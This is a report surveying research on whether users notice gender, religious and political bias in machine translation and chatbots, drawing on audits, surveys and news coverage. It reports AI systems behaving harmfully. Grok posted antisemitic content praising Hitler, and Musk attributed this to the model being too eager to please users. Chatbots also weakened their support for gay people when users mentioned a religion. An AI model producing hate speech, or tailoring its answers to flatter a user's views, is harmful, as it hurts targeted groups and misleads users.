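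| A personal encounter | In the past month, has a chatbot given you an answer that you thought was unfair to a religion? | Yes, no or not sure; if yes, what happened? |

The third question asks people to choose between two opposite views. Cruz and colleagues prefer this to asking whether people agree with a single statement. If researchers have to ask about agreement, they can reverse the statement for a random half of the respondents. The follow-up to the fourth question lets researchers distinguish a prejudiced answer about Muslims from a factual error, such as a wrong date for Easter.

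To find out which kinds of bias people have encountered, researchers should ask a yes-or-no question about each kind instead of offering a list to tick. Pew Research Center (2019) compared the two formats in an experiment with 4,581 American adults, asking whether they or their close family had been through events such as losing a home to foreclosure. Pew now generally avoids tick-lists because yes-or-no questions tend to give more accurate answers.

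Before the main survey, interviewers should ask a few people to explain what they think each question means. Attention checks should require more than one kind of answer. Amat-Lefort and colleagues used one check that required a neutral answer and one that required "strongly agree", so a person who always agreed would fail the first. The sample should be random and, for a national figure, drawn from the whole adult population. Some respondents could also save their chatbot conversations for a month and let researchers check them for bias, which would give real values for sensitivity and specificity.

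## Do users notice when a tool assumes that doctors are men and nurses are women?

Some users notice. In 2021 several people posted lists showing which gender Google Translate assigned to people who cook and people who do research, and news sites reported on them. Users who notice tend to read both languages or to have been described wrongly by the tool themselves. It is hard to say how common they are, because researchers have mostly studied people who were already talking about bias or who were asked about it.

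### How a translator arrives at "he"

Hungarian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "ő egy orvos" can mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". A translation program picks the version that its training text makes more probable. Tinsley explains in *Gender Bias*, a column for a translation magazine, that this choice depends on the noun. The noun has this effect because of how these programs store words. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) describes a method that turns each word into a point in space and puts words that often occur together close to each other. If "doctor" often appears near "man" in the training text, their points will be close together.

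Suppose the program gives "he is a doctor" a probability of 70% and "she is a doctor" 30%. If it always prints the more likely sentence, it will write "he" every time, so a 70% majority in the training text becomes 100% of the output. The pronoun can also depend on details unrelated to gender. Farkas and Németh found that starting the sentence with a capital letter, or leaving out "egy", could change it.

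The problem also occurs when translating from English. "The doctor" has no gender in English, but Italian has "il dottore" and "la dottoressa", and German has "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin". The program has to choose a form, and it again tends towards the more frequent one. Tinsley cites a study in which the masculine German word for an engineer, "Ingenieur", was 75 times as common as the feminine "Ingenieurin". The program may also have to choose a gender in Italian sentences that don't mention a job. "I gave up easily" becomes "mi sono arreso" if the speaker is a man and "mi sono arresa" if she is a woman, so a woman translating her own words may have to correct the translation.

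A masculine noun is weaker evidence than "he" that a tool has assumed a doctor is a man. In *La representación de género en la traducción automática*, Rózsavári (2026) explains that the Royal Spanish Academy regards the masculine as the unmarked form, which can also cover women, while critics argue that this makes women invisible. Women doctors also disagree about which form to use. In a Facebook poll by a Spanish medical newspaper, 65% of the women who answered preferred "médico" and 35% preferred the feminine "médica". Readers may therefore disagree about whether "el médico" in a translation is ordinary Spanish or leaves women out.

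### Who is in a position to see it

Readers can spot a gender that a translation tool invented only if they know the original didn't state one. An English reader who receives "he is a doctor" from a Hungarian colleague has no reason to doubt the "he". The colleague knows that the Hungarian pronoun "ő" is gender-neutral, but may not read the English closely, or at all. The people who depend most on the tool are therefore less able to catch this mistake than bilingual people, who need it least.

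A blogger for Cybozu Labs, a Japanese software research company, also writes that Japanese speakers don't much notice the issue because Japanese has words for "he" and "she". After seeing a complaint about Hungarian, the blogger translated Japanese sentences into Hungarian and back, and found that they came back with genders added.

Users can't notice some gender bias in a chatbot's translation unless they read the language it translates into. In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) asked ChatGPT to translate English sentences about men and women in the same jobs into Bengali. Bengali pronouns show levels of respect but not gender. ChatGPT used the respectful pronoun for the men and an ordinary one for the women.

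### What the early audits counted

For *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 job titles into sentences like "ő egy orvos" in 12 languages and translated them into English with Google Translate in April 2018. This is the 12-language study that Vanmassenhove describes. About 59% of the translations had "he", 12% had "she", 16% had a neutral pronoun, and the rest had no pronoun the researchers could identify. By their figures, women made up 41% of the American workforce in these jobs.

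The gap was widest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where 72% of translations had "he" and 4% had "she". Even in healthcare, "he" was about twice as common as "she", although women were 75% of American health practitioners and 87% of support staff. About a third of the translations from Hungarian had "she", compared with almost none from Japanese.

A translator that gives one answer per job can't match a mixed workforce, however well its makers design it. Farkas and Németh allowed for this in their audit of April 2020, which covered 742 jobs in Hungarian. Suppose women hold 60% of the posts in an occupation. A translator that writes "she" misrepresents the 40% who are men, which is the smallest error possible. One that writes "he" misrepresents 60%. Farkas and Németh define bias as the extra error divided by the smallest possible error:

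bias = (actual error − smallest possible error) / smallest possible error

In this example, "she" scores 0 and "he" scores (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. In a real case, Google Translate scored 1.7 for "statistician" because it made the statistician a man, although 73% of Hungarian statisticians were women.

By this standard, 35% of the jobs received the wrong pronoun, and most of the mistakes were "he" where it should have been "she". Google Translate wrote "he" for 67% of the jobs that Hungarian women mostly do, but "she" for only 14% of those that men mostly do. Even someone who believes that a translator should mirror society would therefore have had good reason to object.

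### What Google changed

Google's first remedy was to show both feminine and masculine translations. In December 2018, Kuczmarski (2018) announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that website users who typed the Turkish "o bir doktor" would get both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". They would also get both forms when translating single English words, such as "surgeon", into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish.

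Google Translate's first system for offering both feminine and masculine translations detected gender-neutral sentences and produced the two versions separately. The versions often differed in more than gender, so the system failed to show them for up to 40% of eligible sentences. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a newer method, which Google introduced in April 2020. The system translates the sentence once and checks whether the English has a gender that the original lacked. If so, a second program rewrites the English with the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed.

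Google used this method to add Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English and to replace its older system for Turkish. It added English into Spanish at the same time, but with the original method. Johnson reports that the new system made at least 90% fewer unsupported gender choices when translating from Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. This measure is stricter than the one in the audits, because it counts as bias any gender that the original doesn't state, even one that matches the workforce. Showing two answers also helps users notice the problem, because it shows them that the original left the gender open.

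However, Farkas and Németh note that in 2020 the change applied to only one sentence at a time, so people who pasted several sentences or uploaded a document still got a single pronoun for each person. It also varied by language pair. According to an editor's note to Tinsley's column, in late July 2021 a Finnish sentence about a doctor was translated into English with both options, but the doctor became a man in French and Portuguese and a woman in Greek.

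Rózsavári's audit suggests that such gaps persisted. Rózsavári used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences about jobs into Spanish. Of 50 roles traditionally associated with men, 49 came out male, including "él es médico" for the doctor, and only the fashion designer did not. Rózsavári also tried 24 jobs traditionally associated with women. Five of the Hungarian words contained "nő", meaning "woman", so the gender was already given. Of the other 19, 17 came out female, including the yoga teacher, the cleaner and the flight attendant. Rózsavári chose the jobs, so the totals don't estimate how often a typical user sees a default gender. The article cites a web page consulted in September 2024, so the translations may be older than the publication date.

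Some of the Spanish looks as if it had passed through English. An extra "un" or "una" often appeared before the job title, which Rózsavári calls an obvious anglicism, and the maintenance worker became "un hombre de mantenimiento", literally "a maintenance man". Farkas and Németh mention that translation systems often use English as a bridge between two other languages. If that happened here, the program had to pick "he" or "she" before it produced the Spanish, in an English version that neither the user nor the final reader saw.

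### The same habit in chatbots

Ghosh and Caliskan had ChatGPT translate 50 Bengali sentences about jobs into English on each of ten days in 2023. It always made 29 of the workers men, including the doctor and the engineer, and 11 women, including the nurse and the hairdresser. Six were always "he/she", and the other four varied. The researchers tested Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish once each and got similar results. ChatGPT never translated the gender-neutral pronouns as "they", although that would have been the most faithful translation.

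The two researchers then added a morning routine to the sentences, and the routine sometimes affected the pronoun more than the job did. A doctor who got up, brushed their teeth and went to work became "he", but everyone who cooked or cleaned became "she", including a doctor who cooked breakfast before work.

Users who give a chatbot the same sentences can also see opposite gender biases, depending on how they enter them. *Does AI Reflect Human Behaviour?* (Smacchia, Za and Arenas, 2023) tested five tools on 30 Italian sentences about ten jobs. Italian often leaves out the subject, so the sentences didn't say whether the worker was a man or a woman. When the researchers pasted all 30 into GPT-3.5 at once, it made every worker a man. When they entered the sentences one by one in a single conversation, starting with the carer, it made 73% of the workers women, because it kept using its first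 pronoun until it was well into the jobs that men mostly do.

Gender stereotypes appear in generated stories as well as in translations. In the 360 GPT-3.5 stories that Talukdar and Salmani collected, construction workers (95% men), nurses (90% women) and doctors (67.5% men) followed the stereotype, but not every job did. Civil engineers were 77.5% male and gynaecologists 85% female, while maths teachers split evenly. Across all nine jobs, 52% of the characters were men and 48% women, so the imbalance within individual jobs isn't visible in the total.

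Talukdar and Salmani generated the stories through internet connections in Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh, with ten stories per job in each country. All ten civil engineers in the stories from India were men, compared with four of the ten in those from Germany. Ten stories are too few to conclude much about one job in one country, but nurses and construction workers followed the stereotype in all four countries.

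GPT-3.5 is an old model, so these percentages don't necessarily describe today's chatbots. The ten models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 leaned towards women in far more occupations than towards men. A user in 2026 may be more likely than Talukdar and Salmani were to get a female doctor, but nearly every nurse may still be a woman.

Training larger models has not removed the underlying associations. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages. It used sentences such as "I am emotional", which has a masculine and a feminine form in Slovak, and measured which form each model gave a higher probability. In every language, the strongest associations linked women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. Within families of models, the larger ones had stronger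 stereotypes, and models trained to follow instructions still had them. The study measured probabilities inside the models, so it doesn't show how often users see a stereotype, and its sentences concern character more than jobs.

### What people have noticed on their own

The best-known complaints came from people whose languages have no "he" or "she". In March 2021, a Finnish Twitter user shared a screenshot in which gender-neutral Finnish sentences had become "He works" and "She takes care of the children", according to Inquirer POP!'s *The Filipino language is gender-neutral*. Lariosa (2021) reported in *Bias through tech?* on 18 March that the co-founder of a Filipino web designers' association had then tried Filipino sentences about laundry and childcare and got similar results.

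Two days later, Dora Vargha posted a list of Hungarian examples, along with an insult aimed at Google. The entertainment site Comic Sands quotes some of the English translations, including "She is beautiful. He is clever," and "She washes the dishes. He builds." Quartz turned a Facebook user's idea into a "poem" of translations from Turkish, in which the soldier and the doctor were "he" and the teacher and the nurse were "she".

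By then, Google had been offering both genders for Finnish and Hungarian for almost a year. The feature only worked on one sentence at a time, which probably explains why each line of Vargha's list still came out with a single pronoun. The list also made the problem visible, since readers can see the pattern in seconds when a dozen sentences are side by side. Users rarely see this in ordinary use, because few people need to translate sentences like "he is clever" and "she is beautiful" together.

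Zhou and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Public Perceptions of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for similar complaints about chatbots. They searched Twitter for "gender bias in chatgpt" and the Chinese social network Weibo for the equivalent phrase about Baidu's chatbot, Ernie. The posts dated from November 2022 to August 2023.

Twitter users noticed many of the gender defaults that researchers measure. They reported that ChatGPT assumed engineers and chief executives were men, favored women as teachers, and had a mother pick up the child from school. One financial skills teacher asked it for famous entrepreneurs and received only men. Some users noticed bias against men, reporting that ChatGPT told a joke about a man but refused to tell one about a woman.

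The complaints about Ernie were mostly about advice. Asked for the best age for a woman to marry, it recommended 20 to 25 and said that women lose value afterwards. Another user asked it to talk a daughter out of doing a PhD, and it complied, while ChatGPT refused. These answers state the prejudice outright, so a reader can object after seeing just one. The assumption that doctors are men is much easier to miss. Talukdar and Salmani similarly argue that a casual user of their stories is unlikely to be alarmed if the doctor is a man two-thirds of the time.

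Many Twitter users spread awareness of bias by sharing research rather than by reporting bias they had noticed themselves. In one test they shared, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to answer wrongly when the right answer went against a stereotype.

### What people recall when someone asks

Interviews reach people who would never post online. Gaba and colleagues asked 25 participants about biased answers they had come across, and 23 reported some. One had found that ChatGPT mentioned "grace" and a "beautiful dress" when describing female chief executives, but leadership when describing male ones. Another had written about their mother, a president, and ChatGPT called her "Miss", although it used "Mr. President" for men. A third had an androgynous first name, which ChatGPT kept replacing with women's names.

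Only one participant mentioned translation. This person had seen Google Translate turn gender-neutral Bengali sentences into "he is playing football" and "she is cooking". Gaba and colleagues class the example as indirect, along with cases people had learned about from friends or Reddit.

Most participants said they recognised bias when they already knew the subject. Their examples fit this, since people know their own names and their mothers' titles. The finding also suggests that a tool's assumption about a stranger, such as an unnamed doctor, is harder to notice than a mistake about oneself.

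The interviewers also showed everyone stories about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and "a person", and asked whether ChatGPT was making assumptions about gender. Several men saw that it had given the unspecified person a gender and linked men with sporty cars and computer science. None of them found the stories about men or women offensive. One said that the model could choose either gender, and that only an unequal distribution would suggest bias. A survey that counted only complaints would have missed that he noticed the choice and had a reasonable ground for not objecting to it.

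Talukdar and Salmani used a cruder test for their job stories, asking the Calgary students how satisfied they were with ChatGPT's results. About a third were satisfied, 27% were dissatisfied and the rest were neutral. 25% of the women and 38% of the men were satisfied, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The answers are hard to interpret. A student could be satisfied because the stories read well, because it seemed realistic that nine in ten nurses were women, or because they hadn't noticed the pattern.

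### Why complaints can't be turned into a percentage

Zhou and Sanfilippo searched for the words "gender bias", so everyone they found had already noticed it or heard of it. Their search would have missed a user who read about a male engineer and thought nothing of it, or one who complained that ChatGPT was "sexist" without using the search phrase. They stopped collecting posts when new ones no longer raised new themes, which is a sensible way to learn what kinds of thing people notice, but not how many people notice them.

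The number of complaints also depends on who is free to complain. Zhou and Sanfilippo found few posts about Ernie, and the ones they recorded in April 2023 were no longer visible that August, which they attribute to censorship. The small number of posts therefore does not show that Chinese users are less likely to notice bias.

MultiLingual's *Google Releases Dataset to Address Gender Bias* describes an "onslaught" of social media users noticing the problem in 2021, but they may have been a tiny share of all users. Google Translate had over 200 million daily users in 2018, according to Prates and colleagues, so 10,000 complaints would be one for every 20,000 daily users. The others may have missed the pattern, seen it and not cared, or never translated a sentence that could show it. A viral post also prompts people to look for the bias, as the Filipino test shows, and what they find then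 doesn't show what they would have noticed on their own.

The interview figure of 23 out of 25 has a similar problem. Gaba and colleagues used a screening survey to recruit people with varied backgrounds, and rated 21 of the 25 as having medium or high knowledge of bias in language models, based partly on whether they had encountered it. The high figure therefore partly reflects who was interviewed, and applying it to the public would be circular.

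### Do people miss a default they share?

If most people picture a man when they read "engineer", many of them could overlook a tool's "he" because it matches what they expect. Smacchia and colleagues provide some evidence on what people picture. They gave Italian speakers their 30 job sentences in English, with the pronouns removed, and asked them to fill in the blanks. Of the 53 people who responded, 42 gave usable answers. The table shows how often the tools and the people chose a man.

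| Job | Five tools | 42 people |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 96% | 83% |
| Bricklayer | 96% | 87% |
| Engineer | 96% | 67% |
| Truck driver | 93% | 90% |
| IT technician | 89% | 66% |
| Customer service worker | 78% | 49% |
| Cleaner | 53% | 29% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 40% | 36% |
| Secretarial assistant | 33% | 38% |
| Carer | 24% | 32% |

People and tools mostly associated jobs with the same gender, though people were less one-sided about engineers and IT technicians. The comparison is rough because the tools' figures include runs where a program kept repeating its first pronoun. The sample was also small, young and highly educated.

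Farkas and Németh found a similar match in Hungary with a better sample. They asked 1,000 people, representative of Hungarian adults, to rate 100 jobs as masculine or feminine. Google Translate's pronoun differed from the public's view for 20 jobs and from the actual workforce for 30. Hungarians would therefore have found fewer faults in the translations by relying on intuition than by checking the census.

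People who share an assumption can still recognise it. At the end of the Italian questionnaire, Smacchia and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about. Nineteen correctly guessed that it was about gender, yet they had still chosen a man in 74% of the sentences about jobs that men mostly do, compared with 83% among the 16 who had no idea. For jobs that women mostly do, they chose a woman more often than the others did (62% against 44%). Knowing the subject did not stop people from following the stereotype, although some may have worked it out only near the end.

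The 16 who had no idea that the study was about gender had each filled the blanks in 30 sentences with words like "he" and "her". Some may have taken it for an English test, since it began by asking about their level of English. But if people can overlook a pattern in pronouns they are writing themselves, they can probably overlook it in a translation they are skimming for its meaning.

None of this directly shows that people who share a tool's assumption about gender are worse at noticing it. Smacchia and colleagues recorded which pronouns people chose but never asked them to judge a tool's translation, while Gaba and colleagues asked for judgments without first recording what each person expected. A proper test would record people's pronoun choices and then ask the same people to judge translations. If sharing the assumption does make it harder to notice, someone who fills in "she" for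 an engineer should be quicker to question a translator's "he" than someone who would also have written "he".

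## Do users notice religious prejudice?

Users have noticed religious prejudice when a chatbot stated it openly, or joked about one religion's gods but refused to joke about another's. Audits have also found prejudice that a user could notice only by comparing many answers, such as leaving Muslims out of stories or giving warmer advice about joining some religions than others.

### From violent stories to missing people

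The best-known audit, *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), tested GPT-3, a language model that came before ChatGPT. GPT-3 completed the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66% of the completions contained words linked to violence, compared with about 15% when the phrase began with "Two Christians". In a test of analogies, the model matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time and "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time.

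The count of violent words was crude. The list included "shot" and "ax", and partial matches counted, so a joke about shots of vodka would have registered as violent, as would the word "relax". But the researchers used the same list for every religion, so these false matches probably don't explain such a large gap.

OpenAI then trained a successor, InstructGPT, to avoid offensive output. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that InstructGPT wrote few violent completions and had only a weak bias against Muslims. When the prompts used common personal names, such as Muslim ones, instead of the names of religions, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger with either kind of prompt. All these models are now old, so the figures don't describe the chatbots of 2026.

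Later audits have looked at which religions appear at all. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, half to study caste and half to study religion. Hindus were overrepresented in every state, while Muslims, who make up 14% of Indians, were almost absent. Showing the model its earlier stories and asking for "a different story" made little difference in three of the states. In the fourth, Odisha, the model wrote more stories about tribal religions but not many more about Muslims.

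Seth and colleagues suggest that a group mentioned only slightly more often than others in the training text can appear in nearly all the output, as the more likely pronoun does in translation. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in four models, which mostly described people as Christian or unaffiliated and rarely as Hindu, Jewish or Muslim.

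### Advice about changing religion

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit of 20 models, most of them current in the spring of 2026, in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They wrote as a lifelong member of one religion who felt drawn to another. They covered 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gives 182 possible moves and, with one answer per model for each move, 3,640 answers.

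GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Its scores agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers, although the scoring instructions described the task as detecting bias, which may have influenced the results. For each religion, the researchers then calculated:

directional preference = average score for joining − average score for leaving

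A positive result means that models encourage people to join a religion more than to leave it. Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest results, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. All 20 models treated some religions differently from others, and Grok 4.20 did so most. The averages don't show some disagreements between models. Buddhism was balanced on average because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while four others, including GPT 5.4, strongly disfavoured it.

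Israelsen and colleagues don't decide whether these differences are bias, since religions differ in how open they are to newcomers and how much they demand of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. A Witness could call that prejudice, while the user's family could find it useful. The user is poorly placed to judge, because someone considering one conversion has no reason to ask about the reverse.

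Models may also favor one religion when they write about several. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites an experiment in which models wrote debates between Christians, Hindus, Muslims and Jews. The Christians won disproportionately often, whether the prompts were in Arabic, English or Russian.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

The prejudice that became widely known was much more blatant. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, according to CBS News, it claimed that people with surnames like "Steinberg" often turn up in "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with this supposed problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

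Users challenged the remark about surnames and pointed out that Grok had misidentified the person it was attacking. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organisation, called the output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Musk’s xAI deletes Grok posts after hate speech backlash*.

xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. According to JNS, a Jewish news agency, the company also suspended the chatbot, removed the faulty code and added safeguards. Its explanations varied. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please users. A later apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours and said the underlying language model was not the cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive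 things on X?*, points to an instruction that xAI had added a few days earlier, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. These causes could have worked together.

People could recognise Grok's praise of Hitler without an audit, and thousands could see it because Grok posts in public. In a private chat, only one person would have seen it, and they might not have told anyone.

In March 2026, X investigated "racist and offensive" posts by Grok, according to Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026). Elliott, a reporter for the British radio station LBC, describes a trend in which users asked Grok for "vulgar" comments and got abuse about Islam and Hinduism. Because these users had asked for something offensive, Grok's replies are weaker evidence of bias than an unprompted insult would be. Showing bias would require evidence that Grok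 abused some religions more readily than others.

### Jokes about some gods but not others

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some Hindu users in India noticed that it would joke about Hindu gods but not about Jesus or Muhammad. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, blamed the chatbot's "Eurocentric and Abrahamic" origins, meaning that its developers knew Christianity, Judaism and Islam better than Hinduism.

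After a Hindu reader emailed the magazine Religion Dispatches to complain that ChatGPT treated religions unequally, one of its writers tested the chatbot. *Via Jokes, ChatGPT Chooses Which Religious Traditions and Figures Deserve Respect* reports that ChatGPT joked about Krishna, Vishnu and Shiva but refused to joke about Jesus, Allah or Muhammad, saying it might offend believers. ChatGPT also joked about Buddha and Zeus, and it refused to joke about Ramakrishna, a Hindu religious figure. The writer concluded that ChatGPT was treating Hindu gods as mythical characters. The Hindu users were therefore right about the unequal treatment, although it affected other religions as well.

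A similar complaint about Meta's chatbot was harder to confirm. In July 2024, the hashtag #ShameOnMetaAI trended after people used the chatbot to write jokes about Ram and Vishnu. Pahwa (2024) notes in *About offensive AI outputs* that some users said it had refused to joke about Muhammad, while others posted screenshots of such jokes. Pahwa's own test also gave inconsistent results. Since the same request can produce either a joke or a refusal, one of each is too little evidence that the chatbot treats the religions differently.

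A complaint about Google's Gemini in early 2024 involved both religion and politics. A user asked about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and Gemini answered that some experts considered his policies fascist, citing his party's Hindu nationalism and its violence against religious minorities. Nover's *A warning from India* reports that a minister from Modi's party accused Google of breaking the law. The government sent Google a notice and the company apologised, according to Business Standard's *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India*. An Indian Muslim might have thought the answer fair, and partisans disagree about bias in much the same way.

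Business Standard adds that ChatGPT and Gemini have since avoided questions and jokes about religion in India. This treats religions more equally, but believers who want to talk about religion get worse service.

Users can sometimes see a chatbot compare religions in its response to a single request. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) reports that a user asked Grok to remove "fake gods" from an image and it left Jesus in. Grok cited historical sources and Christian claims, but said it had no religious beliefs of its own. Evidence that Jesus lived doesn't settle whether he was divine, so a follower of another religion could reasonably see this as favouritism.

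### What believers expect to hear

Public complaints are a poor guide to what most believers think. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* surveyed a broader group of people as part of an audit of 27 models. The audit asked the models 150 questions about matters such as forgiveness and marriage. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader.

They also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to such questions. The average response was close to "maybe". People who were more religious expected it more, but even non-religious people considered religion moderately relevant.

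These results overstate the general gap between expectations and answers, because the researchers picked the 150 questions with the largest mismatches from a pool of 343. They also asked people about a conversation "between two ordinary people", not one with a chatbot. A woman might expect a friend from church to suggest prayer and still prefer a computer not to. The researchers didn't ask whether people had noticed chatbots leaving religion out, so the survey measures a possible reason for complaint rather than awareness of a problem.

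The paper is inconsistent about how often models mention religion when answering questions about grief. Its results section lists grief among the topics where they mention religion more often, but its discussion lists it among those where they do so least.

### When respect for one group looks like prejudice to another

A chatbot can also change its answer to suit the user's religion. Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, tested this with eight hostile statements, such as "I am of the view that being gay is wrong". They used each statement alone and with each of four introductions, such as "I am a Conservative Muslim". They sent each version ten times to both ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, collecting 800 answers in February 2024.

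The researchers measured what share of the words openly supported gay people, for example by calling homosexuality a natural variation. Bard wrote longer answers when it knew the user's religion or country, which lowers the share even if the amount of support stays the same. The table therefore also gives the average number of supportive words per answer, calculated from the study's totals.

| What the user mentioned | ChatGPT: share | ChatGPT: words | Bard: share | Bard: words |
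|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 24 | 54% | 71 |
| Being a conservative Muslim | 8% | 13 | 28% | 47 |
| Being an Orthodox Christian | 8% | 13 | 28% | 62 |
| Living in Saudi Arabia | 9% | 15 | 53% | 98 |
| Living in Russia | 11% | 18 | 54% | 121 |

Both chatbots gave less support when the user mentioned a religion. Bard used more supportive words when the user mentioned a country, so it was not simply avoiding arguments with users from conservative backgrounds. Neither chatbot became openly hostile, and explicit support for anti-gay opinions stayed below 2% of the words in every case. Much of the text was neutral information or remarks about differing opinions. The study can't isolate the effect of Islam because the Muslim introduction included the word "conservative" and the Christian one did not.

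A conservative Muslim might find the adapted answer respectful and the ordinary one preachy. A gay reader who compared the two could object that the chatbot defends gay people less firmly when a user mentions a religion. Assuming that a Muslim wants less support for gay people may also be prejudiced, since many Muslims are gay or have gay relatives. Vicsek and colleagues argue that chatbots can adapt to cultures but should keep to basic human rights. Someone who believes chatbots should defer to each user's religion would reject that limit.

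Each user normally sees only one version of the answer, so neither the Muslim nor the gay reader is likely to discover the difference without running a test.

### What a general question hides

None of the large awareness surveys gives a separate figure for religious bias. The Indonesian survey combined religion with gender and politics in one question, and the Calgary and 47-country surveys covered bias in general. The scale that Amat-Lefort and colleagues tested comes closer, but its statement about biased assumptions combines the user's religious and cultural background.

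People with opposite complaints would give the same answer to a general question about whether chatbots are biased on religion. A Muslim who has seen a chatbot stereotype Muslims as terrorists would say yes, and so would an atheist who thinks chatbots are too protective of Islam.

A national average hides what happens to small groups. Suppose 2% of a country's people belong to a minority religion, half of them have seen prejudice against it in a chatbot's answers, and nobody else has. The national figure would be 1%, which would look negligible. Asking about religion separately would not be enough, because a random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 20 members of the minority, and their answers would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Researchers would need to recruit extra people from each religion and ask them what the chatbot wrote.

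## Do users see political bias, and do they agree on which way it leans?

When researchers show Americans a chatbot's answers to political questions, both Republicans and Democrats tend to see a left-leaning slant, though Republicans see a stronger one. Perceived slant is the political direction readers see in an answer, whatever its makers intended. It differs from bias because readers can see a slant in a fair answer or miss one in an unfair answer.

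### What 10,007 Americans saw

The largest study of perceived slant is by the American political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, explains that they put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty. Hall thought the political quizzes other researchers had given models were too unlike ordinary use, so the team tried to ask what a typical user might ask.

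According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans then compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 judgements, 18 each. If spread evenly, that gives at least 250 judgements of each model on each topic.

Comparing answers in pairs helps because people differ in what they call slanted. Someone who finds most things left-wing would lower the score of any answer she happened to read. A simple way to write this is:

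rating = slant of the answer + reader's own shift

When a user rates two answers to the same question, any shift in her ratings affects both equally, so subtracting one rating from the other removes it. But the difference only shows which answer is further left. If all 24 models leaned left, the least left-leaning one would look right-wing compared with the others, even though it wasn't neutral.

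To find out which answers readers see as neutral, researchers have to ask whether an answer is slanted at all. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the team's later results, describes asking readers whether an answer is slanted and in which direction, then averaging their replies. In an invented example, "left" counts as −1, "not slanted" as 0 and "right" as +1. If 50 of 100 readers choose left, 35 see no slant and 15 choose right, the answer scores (15 − 50) / 100 = −0.35.

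On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI ranked second for perceived slant among both parties.

Harrison also reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Democrats seeing a slant in models from seven of eight companies, though some of those slants may have been very small.

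The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw less slant in the new answers, thought they were better and said they would be more likely to use the model, though Republicans' interest rose only modestly. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", so readers may have been responding to fairer content or just to a more cautious tone.

Hall's essay covers the major models released by late summer 2025. Readers rated all of them except Google's Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, with Musk's Grok furthest left. According to the essay's introduction, even Democrats saw a left-wing bias in almost all models, but its breakdown by party shows that they saw it in three of the five. Republicans saw more slant in every model than Democrats and independents did.

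Supporters of each party liked answers that leaned their way more than supporters of the other party did. Yet Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they scored as unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans seem to want neutral answers rather than flattery. That may be right, but people can also call an answer slanted because they dislike it, which would produce some of the same pattern. Hall discloses paid advisory work, unrelated to the research, for Meta, which makes its own models.

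### Could a neutral answer look hostile?

Partisans often see a neutral news report as hostile to their own side, a tendency known as the hostile media effect. The same effect could make a fair chatbot look slanted. A Republican and a Democrat who read the same balanced answer about gun control might each complain that it favours the other side.

The readers in the 2025 study mostly did not disagree in this way. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that readers were simply mistaking factual information for political slant, because members of both parties and independents saw slant across many topics. They also chose questions that involve competing values, which facts alone cannot settle.

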